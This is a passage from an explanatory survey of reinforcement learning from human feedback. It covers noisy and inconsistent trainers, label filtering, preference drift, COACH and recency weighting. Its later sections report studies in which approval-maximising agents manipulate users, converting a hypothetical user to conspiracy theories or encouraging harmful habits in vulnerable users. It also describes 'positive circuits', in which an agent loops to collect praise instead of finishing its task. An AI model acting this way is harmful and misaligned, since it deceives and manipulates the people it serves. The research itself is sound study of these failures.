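For a trainer who comments on every step, the gap is 1.2 at 80% accuracy, 0.4 at 60% and −0.4 at 40%. At 40%, the trainer on average rewards the agent for doing the wrong thing. A trainer who is always right but comments on only 20% of steps produces the same gap of 0.4 as one who comments on every step with 60% accuracy, but the feedback is far less noisy.

The agent in this experiment could not distinguish the trainer's reward from the environment's, so it could not discount bad feedback. The experiment also tested no feedback accuracies between 40% and 60%. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) covered this range in a pole-balancing task, with simulated feedback on every step. At 50% accuracy, all four methods tested did worse than plain Q-learning. At 51%, adding feedback to the reward did slightly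 better than plain Q-learning. One percentage point can matter because a training run lasted up to 400,000 steps, long enough for a tiny advantage to accumulate. The averages covered only 20 runs, however, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

### Which faults damage a reward model

Comparisons can go wrong in more ways than a simple "good" or "bad". Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated trainers, each with one fault, to test methods that learn from comparisons. Every trainer starts from a task's true reward, and then:

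- *Mistake* picks the wrong clip in 10% of comparisons, at random.
- *Stoc* picks each clip with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs mostly when the clips are almost equally good.
- *Myopic* cares most about how a clip ends. It discounts earlier steps so heavily that the first step of a 50-step clip counts for less than 1% as much as the last.
- *Equal* calls a tie when the clips are close.
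- *Skip* declines to answer when neither clip shows much good behaviour.

Wrong answers from the Mistake and Stoc trainers often led to poor performance. Ties and skipped questions did little harm, and on a difficult task with a four-legged robot, agents learned better from trainers that gave ties or skipped questions than from one that always picked the better clip. This is a good reason to give people a "can't tell" button.

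*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for most of these trainers. The agents in the table used PEBBLE, which has agents explore before asking for feedback and updates old rewards.

| Simulated trainer | Walking robot, total reward | Button pressing, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 877 | 100% |
| Calls close pairs a tie | 931 | 100% |
| Skips pairs with little good behaviour | 904 | 100% |
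| Judges mostly by the end of the clip | 763 | 99.8% |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 749 | 93.1% |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 431 | 22.0% |

The agents in the last row did badly even though they received twice as many comparisons as those in the row above. If errors are random, a comparison with a 10% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.53 bits of information, and one with a 30% chance carries at most 0.12. The walking robot therefore got at most 266 bits from 500 comparisons with 10% errors, and at most 119 bits from 1,000 comparisons with 30% errors.

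### How consistent people are

Real people are not very consistent, even with themselves. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had university students judge 800 machine translations from German into English. Sixteen rated them on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared them in pairs. Some items appeared twice. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

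| Agreement (alpha) | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same item twice | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Different people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Different people, after adjusting for each rater's scale | 0.28 | – |
| Different people, only the most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The adjustment subtracts each rater's average from their scores and divides by the spread, which removes the difference between generous and strict raters. It doesn't apply to comparisons, which have no scale. The last row includes only 8 of the 16 students who gave ratings and 5 of the 14 who compared pairs, so the extra agreement required discarding at least half of each group.

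Many researchers assume that comparing is easier and more reliable than rating, but Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* says they rarely offer evidence for it. These results don't prove the opposite, because the groups were small, the last row depends on where the researchers set the cut-off, and the difference in how often people agreed with themselves was not statistically significant. The students also found comparisons slightly easier, except when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

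Kreutzer and colleagues then fitted reward models to the judgements and used them to train the translation program. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. Dropping the inconsistent raters did not raise the score further. Training with a reward model fitted to clean, computer-generated scores for the same translations gave 28.2, so the noise in people's ratings lowered the score very little. With unlimited clean scores, the program reached 32.5, which means the small number of ratings was a much bigger limitation than their quality.

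This was probably because several fluent speakers had rated each translation and the researchers averaged their scores. An earlier project had collected 148,000 ratings from users of an online shop, but these covered about 70,000 product titles, so there were only about two ratings per title to average. The translation program failed to learn from them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) gives this as a case in which noise may have prevented learning altogether.

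An agent can also estimate C by repeating questions. A trainer whose errors are random gives the same yes-or-no answer twice with probability C² + (1 − C)², which is 82% when C is 0.9 and 52% when C is 0.6. The agent could distinguish the better trainer from someone answering at random after a few dozen repeats, but would need well over a thousand for the worse one. A trainer with a fixed misconception would appear perfectly accurate, because they would make the same mistake both times.

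### Filtering out suspect labels

Another approach is to look for individual labels that are probably wrong. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training, a label that contradicts the general pattern has an unusually high loss. RIME, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, uses this to sort comparisons:

1. Compute the loss for each comparison, which is high if the trainer's choice surprised the reward model.
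2. Trust the label if the loss is below a threshold. The threshold is more lenient early in training, when even correct labels can surprise the model.
3. Reverse the label if the loss is above 6.9, which means the model gave the chosen clip less than a 1 in 1,000 chance.
4. Leave out the labels in between, and refit the model to the rest.

RIME uses the reward model to check the same labels it learns from, so if the model starts out wrong, it may discard good labels and become even less accurate. RIME therefore first trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward that the agent uses for exploration, so that it doesn't start from random values. Without this step, the walking robot's score with 30% wrong labels fell from 741 to 457.

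The next table compares several methods at the same error rate. Label smoothing replaces a label that is 100% for A with one that is 95% for A and 5% for B. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they allowed for a 10% chance that an answer was random.

| Method, with 30% wrong labels | Walking robot | Four-legged robot | Button pressing | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
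| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE, dropping up to 30% of labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing hardly helped, probably because it treats right and wrong labels alike. Simply dropping the most surprising labels worked almost as well as RIME on two of the tasks, but its 30% limit happened to match the true error rate, which a designer would not normally know.

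Even with filtering, noisier feedback requires more labels. With 500 comparisons, RIME's walking robot scored 909 at a 10% error rate, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. With 1,000 comparisons at 30%, it scored 741, still well below the 909 it reached with 500 at 10%.

Asking again about a doubtful label may be better than dropping it. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) applies a similar filter to labels from an AI model and sends some of the uncertain ones to a reliable trainer. The method matched or beat PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer labels from that trainer.

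### Mistakes on close calls

The random errors in these experiments are the easiest kind to filter. Suppose the reward model gives clip A a 95% chance of being preferred. A correct label has a loss of 0.05 and a wrong one has a loss of 3.0, so a loss threshold can catch the mistake. If the clips are so close that the model gives each a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69 whichever the trainer picks. No threshold can then separate mistakes from correct labels, and people probably make most of their mistakes on these close pairs.

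*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with simulated trainers whose mistakes depended on the clips. Some erred more when the clips were similar, others when the reward model was least certain. RIME's performance fell considerably in some of these settings, and methods without any filter beat it in most of them. But when mistakes depended on how forcefully the robot moved its joints, RIME performed slightly better on the walking task than it did with random mistakes.

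Some of these simulated trainers give worse feedback than real people do. The one based on the model's uncertainty gets all the closest pairs wrong, whereas a person who can't tell two clips apart should be right about half the time. Its errors consistently mislead the model instead of only adding noise, as a confused person's would. The results are therefore better evidence that filters miss some kinds of error than of how much harm this does in practice.

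People's errors seem to follow patterns. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no robotics background to train a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers were wrong according to a reward function written by experts. If those errors had been random, 100 answers would have carried only about 3 bits of information, enough to choose one option out of eight. Yet RIME learned to do several backflips in a row from the students' answers. The students were probably right about the clips that mattered most and wrong about close comparisons, or they disagreed with the experts about what makes a good backflip.

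*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports even higher error rates. In two sets of human comparisons of a robot hand handling a pen, 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted the task's reward. The paper treats these labels as exceptionally noisy, but carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the 60%, since random guessing would contradict the reward only about half the time. People may have been judging something that the reward doesn't measure, such as how natural the movement looked.

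Errors on close calls do less damage than the same number of random errors, provided the trainer is still right more often than not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the error-free answer. The reward models still followed the same overall trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely. Few robotics projects can collect that many comparisons to average out the noise.

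### Disagreement that is not error

Datasets of human preferences for training language models have similar problems. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in commonly used datasets are wrong. But calling a label wrong requires a standard of correctness, and sometimes there isn't one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long.

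If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, their labels look the same as those of a single trainer who wants short answers and labels correctly 60% of the time. An agent that follows the majority always gives short answers, and more labels only make it more certain. As a result, 40% of its users get the answer they like less. Filtering out errors can make this worse, because the filter may discard or reverse the minority's labels.

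Asking people the same question twice helps to separate error from disagreement. Someone who changes their answer is unsure or careless, but two people who give different answers and repeat them probably want different things. In the translation study, people agreed with themselves much more than with each other, which suggests that differences in taste or standards caused part of the disagreement. An agent that serves one person can learn that person's preference, but if it serves everyone, someone has to make a choice that statistics can't settle about whose preference counts.

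Disagreement also varies from question to question. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that people readily agree when one answer ignores a clear instruction, but not when one answer is more practical and the other more sympathetic. Methods that assume the same error rate for every label therefore overestimate it for easy questions and underestimate it for hard ones. CleanRM uses a small set of trusted labels to correct for this. These labels help only if there is good reason to think they are correct, which is easier to defend when an answer ignores an instruction than when the question is one of tone.

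### Letting the environment overrule the trainer

If the environment supplies its own reward, an agent can find a trainer's mistakes by checking the results. Yu and colleagues used this to choose between four ways of applying feedback: adding it to the reward, adding it to the estimated value of an action, letting it influence the choice of action, or sometimes letting it determine the action outright. Their algorithm does the following:

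1. Keep a score for each method, and pick one at random, favouring those with higher scores.
2. Use that method for a whole episode and add up the environment's reward, leaving out the trainer's.
3. Move the method's score towards that total. Also move the scores of other methods, in proportion to how likely they were to have chosen the same actions.
4. Start the next episode.

No method was best in every condition. When feedback was often wrong, the two methods that acted directly on the agent's choices did far worse than the other two. When the trainer's reward was ten times as large, the two methods that relied on rewards and values did worse, even at 80% accuracy. The researchers also added plain Q-learning as a fifth option and made the other four give wrong guidance after 200 episodes. The algorithm detected the change from the falling reward and adapted.

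Ten volunteers also trained agents, five times each. In Pac-Man, the algorithm learned better than any single method. In pole balancing, where the volunteers found it hard to judge the continuous motion, the individual methods were only slightly better than learning without a trainer.

This remedy takes time, because the agent has to act on bad feedback before it can learn that the results are poor. It also works only if the environment's reward describes what people want. With a badly designed reward, like the one in the boat race, the agent would overrule a trainer who was right.

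## When the trainer's aims or standards change

Majority votes and filters for suspect labels work only if the trainer wants the same thing throughout. Suppose someone praises the thermostat in January for heating the bedroom to 68°F and criticises it in March for doing the same. A filter would probably treat the criticism as a mistake, because it contradicts two months of praise. But the trainer may have meant it, for one of these reasons:

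- *The trainer wants something else.* They have found that they sleep better in a cool room. The agent should unlearn what it learned in January.
- *The trainer wants the same thing but expects more.* They always wanted 70°F. In January the thermostat usually left the room at 60°F, so 68°F was an improvement. By March it usually gets within a degree, and 68°F is a disappointment.
- *The trainer has learned how the agent responds.* Ignoring small faults had no effect, so they now criticise every one. Their use of the button has changed, although their aim and standard have not. Players in Sophie's Kitchen changed their habits in a similar way once they saw that their feedback worked.

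The agent receives the same button press in all three cases.

### Five months with Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world where people chat and act by typing commands. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let its users train a software agent from May to October 2000, and describe the results in *Cobot*.

Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, introducing two users, commenting on the mood of the room or starting a "roll call", a word game in which everyone who agrees with a statement joins in. Users could reward or punish it at any time, and hugging or spanking it counted as weaker feedback. Cobot credited the feedback to its latest action. It learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, so one keen trainer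 couldn't dominate.

In five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 pieces of feedback from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. For most users, Cobot's policy stayed close to random.

Cobot did learn what its most active trainers liked. User M gave feedback 594 times and loved roll calls. Cobot's policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time, and its behaviour shifted strongly towards them whenever User M was present. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for User S chose these 38% of the time, compared with 11% for an agent choosing at random.

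Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, including the average from these two users. In most reinforcement learning experiments, that would mean the agent was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations. Users may have grown bored, because people on LambdaMOO valued novelty and a feature that delighted them at first could later irritate them. Users may also have seen no need to keep rewarding Cobot, or to punish an occasional mistake, once it behaved as they wished.

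A drop in average reward can have several causes, because the average combines how often people respond with what they think. Suppose a user praises 80 of Cobot's first 1,000 actions and punishes 20, for an average of 0.06. Later the user praises 24 of 1,000 and punishes 6, and the average drops to 0.018. The user may be satisfied and rarely bother to respond, or may be bored and no longer paying attention. The average would also drop if an irritated user punished more actions than before.

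Cobot's total feedback, positive and negative combined, also fell, so growing irritation alone can't explain the decline. The evidence that users stopped giving feedback because they were satisfied is fairly good for Users M and S, since Cobot was doing what they had rewarded, but weaker for everyone else, because Cobot had learned so little about them. Isbell and colleagues base the case for boredom mainly on their own experience of LambdaMOO and admit that it is hard to quantify.

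A designer who relies on average reward could make things worse, because an agent that asks for help whenever its average reward falls would keep interrupting the people it had served best.

Some apparent changes of mind are also predictable. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had just been several, or when Cobot repeated one. Cobot's state description included recent roll calls, so Cobot could learn this as a fixed preference that depended on the situation. If the description had left them out, User O would have seemed to like roll calls at some times and dislike them at others for no reason.

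### Judging the agent against its own past

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge an action by itself or by comparison with what the agent usually does. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50, the harshest punishment, to +50, the greatest reward.

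The dog followed a script, whatever feedback it received. In the first two attempts it was either "bad" (it walked straight through the green), "alright" (it avoided the green but took a detour) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third attempt, every dog took the detour. All the trainers therefore judged the same first step, but with different expectations:

| Behaviour in the first two attempts | Mean feedback on the detour's first step | Median |
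|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. This is a problem for TAMER and most other methods described so far, which assume that an action in a given state deserves the same feedback at any stage of training.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action:

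A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of Q over all actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one. The advantage is therefore positive if an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative if it is worse.

For example, an agent might control a heater with three settings in a cold room. Off is worth 0, low is worth 5 and high is worth 10, and for simplicity these values stay fixed while the agent learns. The agent chooses its preferred setting 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

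| Agent's usual setting | V | Advantage of low | Advantage of high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.75 | +4.25 | +9.25 |
| Low | 5.00 | 0 | +5.00 |
| High | 9.25 | −4.25 | +0.75 |

Even with an unchanging aim, a trainer who followed this formula would praise the low setting at first, then ignore it, and finally criticise it. Praise for the high setting would fade as the agent came to use it regularly.

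The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. The formula predicts that trainers whose dog had already taken the detour twice would be neutral about a third detour, since it was no better or worse than usual. Instead, these trainers gave the most negative feedback, although their scores did not differ significantly from those of trainers with a good dog. This may be partly because the instructions asked for the fastest route. The trainers had also seen the dog ignore two rounds of feedback, and some may have punished it harder to get a reaction.

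### COACH

If feedback is an advantage, the agent can use it to adjust its policy directly. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, applies the update

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, f is the trainer's feedback and α is the step size. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ raises π(s, a) fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the extra feedback that some actions receive because the agent chooses them more often.

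Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, using a standard policy with one adjustable number per action and a learning rate of α = 0.1. A single reward of +1 raises the chance of the praised action from 50% to 52.5%. If the chance is already 90%, the same reward raises it to 90.2%. Any praise strengthens the action, even if it is fainter than earlier praise. Silence leaves the policy unchanged, so a satisfied trainer can stop responding without undoing any of the training.

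If the feedback equals the true advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. In practice, the trainer has to watch the agent to estimate its usual behaviour.

TAMER handles fading praise differently because it predicts the size of the next signal. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used a rapid series of rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it then drove forward. If the predicted reward was, say, 5 for staying and 3 for driving, a reward of 1 would pull the prediction for staying down towards 1, and the robot would drive once that prediction fell below 3. With COACH, the same reward would have made the robot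 more likely to stay.

In the main robot test, the TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH matched each feedback signal to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and gave gradually less credit to the actions before that. A special +4 reward gave credit to actions from the previous several minutes.

One of the researchers used COACH to train five behaviours, each in under two minutes:

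- following a ball;
- approaching the ball when it was far away and retreating when it was near;
- hiding from the ball;
- travelling back and forth between the ball and a cylinder;
- driving to the cylinder.

To teach the last behaviour, the trainer used the ball as a lure, as animal trainers do. The robot followed the ball to the cylinder, received a +4 reward, and afterwards went there without the ball. TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills, partly because it forgot earlier training.

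The trainer in this test knew how COACH worked and deliberately gave the kind of feedback it needs, so the results show what a skilled trainer can achieve. A beginner might take much longer.

### How often people change their answers

COACH deals with rising standards, but it doesn't show how often people's aims change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

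On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time, and more often on hard questions. Models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions also agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

The researchers then split people by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. Personalised models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. This gap is partly true by definition, since anyone who answers erratically is hard to predict. Better evidence of drift is that errors for the least stable group increased as more questions passed since training. The increase was significant for three of the four training sessions tested.

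Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for shortcuts. A program should rely on the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but the choices alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

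Asking a trainer the same question twice within a session can help separate drift from carelessness. A trainer who only makes random slips should contradict themselves about as often within a session as between sessions, while one whose view is changing should do so more often between sessions.

### Why more labels do not cure drift

Extra labels average out random errors, but old labels become misleading if the trainer's aim changes. For example, suppose the trainer repeatedly reports their ideal temperature. Each report has a random error with variance s², and the true ideal moves by D degrees from one report to the next. The agent estimates the current ideal by averaging the last n reports.

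The random errors contribute s²/n to the expected squared error of the estimate. The average report is about n/2 reports old, so the estimate also lags behind the true ideal by about Dn/2. Squaring the lag and adding the two parts gives

squared error ≈ s²/n + D²n²/4

The first term shrinks as n grows, and the second increases. Setting the derivative to zero gives −s²/n² + D²n/2 = 0, so the error is lowest at

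n = (2s²/D²)^(1/3)

For s = 1°F and D = 0.01°F, the best window is about 27 reports:

| Reports averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25.000 | 25.001 |

With 1,000 reports, the estimate has almost no noise, but it is off by 5°F because it is out of date. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured D for a real trainer of this kind.

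More frequent reports do help. If the trainer reports ten times as often while their ideal drifts at the same daily rate, D falls to 0.001°F and the best window grows to 126 reports. The typical error drops from about 0.24°F to 0.11°F, a factor of about 2.2. Without drift, averaging ten times as many reports would cut the error by a factor of about 3.2.

Most live trainers give too little feedback for this to work well. Over five months, 218 of Cobot's 254 users gave too little feedback to fill a window of 27.

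The best window also depends on the kind of change. If someone's ideal temperature suddenly moves from 70°F to 64°F and stays there, the agent should detect the change, discard every report from before it, and average all the later ones.

### Giving recent feedback more weight

A program can reduce the weight of old labels gradually instead of using a fixed window. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adds this to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The resulting method, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss of each comparison by γ^k, where k is the comparison's age in time steps. This γ is different from the discount factor, which applies to future reward. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight after about 14 steps.

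To simulate a change in preferences, the researchers spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps and switched from one automatic judge to another partway through. They tested how well the trained model predicted the second judge's choices. Ordinary DPO did badly when the judges often disagreed and the switch came late, because most of its training labels came from the first judge. In such conditions, the accuracy gap between NS-DPO and the ordinary methods reached 20%. When the preferences didn't change, NS-DPO did as well as DPO.

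NS-DPO also did better when preferences changed gradually. In one test, the labels moved from typical American opinions to those of Brazil, Germany or Japan. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for the ordinary methods. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

In the usual analysis without drift, four times as many labels halve the bound on the model's expected loss of reward. With drift, Son and colleagues find that halving their bound takes sixteen times as many labels, for a fixed total amount of change.

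All of this drift was artificial, and some experiments gave NS-DPO information that a real system would lack. In one set, the researchers calculated γ from the time of the switch, but a live trainer rarely announces that a change is coming or when it will happen. Their formula gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81.

Recency weighting also has drawbacks that these tests didn't measure. A trainer may judge a rare but dangerous situation only once, and that judgment will gradually lose its influence even though it is still correct. If the latest answers are worse because the trainer is tired, the program gives the worst data the most weight.

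Even so, the method remains a standard suggestion. *Controllable AI* (2026) cites it as a remedy for changing preferences. The paper adds that another common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from a trusted earlier model, does not update an outdated reward.

### Noticing that something has changed

A program that could detect a change in the trainer's aims or standards would not have to forget old feedback at a constant rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for people whose labels drift. A calibration task can be as simple as asking an old question again.

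A small set of calibration questions can reveal a major change in a trainer's aims but will usually miss slow drift. Suppose a trainer normally changes 10% of their answers through carelessness. The program repeats ten old questions and raises an alarm if at least four answers are different. If the trainer's aims haven't changed, the chance of a false alarm is 1.3%. If they have shifted so much that half the answers change, the program detects the shift 83% of the time. If 20% of the answers change, it detects the shift 12% of the time.

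*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) lists more elaborate methods for reinforcement learning, including statistical tests that search logged interactions for the point where the best behaviour changed. These tests need enough data from before and after the change, which a live trainer may take weeks to provide.

Other researchers have built programs that adapt continuously. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) describes a scoring model that followed shifts in preference when researchers introduced new, biased data every 500 steps. The shifts were large and regular, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the model would follow a person whose preferences change slowly.

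An agent can also learn about a change from its own mistakes, if someone corrects them. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested this with language-model agents that kept written notes on each user's preferences. One version could ask questions before acting, another could receive corrections afterwards, and a third, PAHF, could do both. After the agents had learned the preferences of simulated users, the researchers changed those preferences and let the agents train again. The table gives success rates in tests without any feedback:

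| Agent | Household tasks, before change | Household tasks, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up performing worse than an agent with no notes at all. Its notes listed Coke as the user's preference, so it didn't ask and kept bringing Coke after the user had switched to Sprite. In shopping, even this agent improved after the change, perhaps because it had had more practice. Comparisons between agents are therefore more informative than comparisons over time.

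Liang and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. If an agent is certain of its outdated beliefs and is never corrected, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. An agent makes at most one mistake per change if its first mistake after each change brings a correction that reveals the right answer.

That guarantee depends on the user always objecting to mistakes. The simulated users did, but Cobot's users often let mistakes pass. An agent that asks for help when it is uncertain should therefore also check some of what it is confident about.

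### When the agent changes what the trainer wants

In the cases above, the trainer's aims changed independently of the agent. But an agent that maximises approval can also get more of it by making the trainer easier to please.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model changing standards with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, which the agent's actions can alter. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He hates them at first and rates them −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates them +100.

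If doing nothing earns 0, showing the material earns −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. An agent that plans at least three steps ahead therefore earns the most by converting Bob, even though he would have objected beforehand. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of cases in which a person changes their mind once and permanently. In these cases, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the person's long-run ratings would be higher after it.

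They count TAMER among the methods that score each moment by the person's opinion at that moment. The basic TAMER agent avoids this particular problem because it looks only one step ahead and would never accept the initial −100. Agents that treat praise as reward and plan ahead might accept it.

Short-sighted agents can still do harm. Clickbait earns a click now but loses the user's trust later, so an agent that ignores the future will choose it. A longer planning horizon lets the agent account for that loss, but also gives it time to influence the user in slower ways.

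Another option is to learn the person's preferences once and never update them. The agent then gains nothing by making Bob easier to please. But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when training starts, the agent will keep showing them to him and pull him back whenever he begins to doubt them. Scoring all of the agent's behavior by Bob's final opinion is worse, because the agent can ignore any objections he had earlier.

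Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a serious flaw in each. The most cautious one lets the agent take only actions that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as the agent doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out every action.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged their harmful habits. The model learned to do this with those users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

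In most of these results, the model exploited what users already wanted or failed to notice. The closest test to Bob's case involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to play down the risks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it assumes that harmful choices are pleasant for everyone in the short term, but they argue that a model could still learn to identify the people who do find them pleasant.

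Designers also influence trainers on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers reworded the question people answered when comparing behaviour, to bring their judgements closer to the learning algorithm's assumptions. One new wording led to better reward functions, while another had no consistent benefit. The researchers aimed to change how people judged behaviour without changing what they wanted from it, but the same technique could change either.

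*Constructive Alignment* (2026) replies to Carroll and colleagues that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that developers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. The two positions overlap, because Carroll and colleagues also want to allow useful influence, and mention tutoring and therapy as services meant to change people. Deciding which changes are acceptable is harder. Asking the user doesn't settle it, because Bob would give opposite answers before and after his conversion.

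## Trainers who praise more than they criticise

An agent that maximises approval can also fail its trainer without changing anyone's mind if the trainer praises more than they criticise, as most trainers do. In Sophie's Kitchen, 69.8% of rewards were positive, as were 66.22% of the students' evaluations in Mountain Car. If the task ends at a goal and the agent plans ahead, it may avoid the goal to keep collecting praise, even if it can tell more praise from less.

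### How circling can pay better than finishing

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, three steps from a goal. The trainer gives it +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back, and the session ends when it arrives. Walking straight to the goal has a return of

1 + γ + γ²

Stepping forward and back forever has a return of

1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Walking to the goal | Stepping forward and back forever | Reward the last step needs to beat turning back |
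|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.00 | more than 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 2.89 | more than 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 25.38 | more than 24.6 |

At a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the robot earns even more, 3.61, if it walks to the last square before the goal and then steps back and forth. With these rewards, circling is worth more than finishing once γ exceeds about 0.82. The trainer can offer a bigger reward for reaching the goal, but at γ = 1 no finite reward is big enough. Punishing each step back as much as they reward each step forward would also make finishing the better option.

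In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone named the *positive circuits* problem. A positive circuit is a series of actions that leads back to where it began and earns more praise than criticism on the way. Researchers already knew that rewards written by programmers could create such loops. Knox and Stone expected human trainers to create them routinely, because 45 of the 46 people in two earlier experiments with TAMER had given more praise than criticism, and the other had given equal amounts.

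### Why earlier agents looked only a little way ahead

When programmers write the reward, they rarely set the discount factor below 0.9. Systems that learned from people mostly used lower values: 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie and 0 for TAMER. One prosthesis controller used 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its full value. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern, and they thought positive circuits could justify it.

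*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports six experiments on the question. The first used Mountain Car and the models of approval that TAMER had learned from 19 trainers. New agents, each with one of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, practised for 4,000 attempts with a model's predictions as their only reward. An attempt stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

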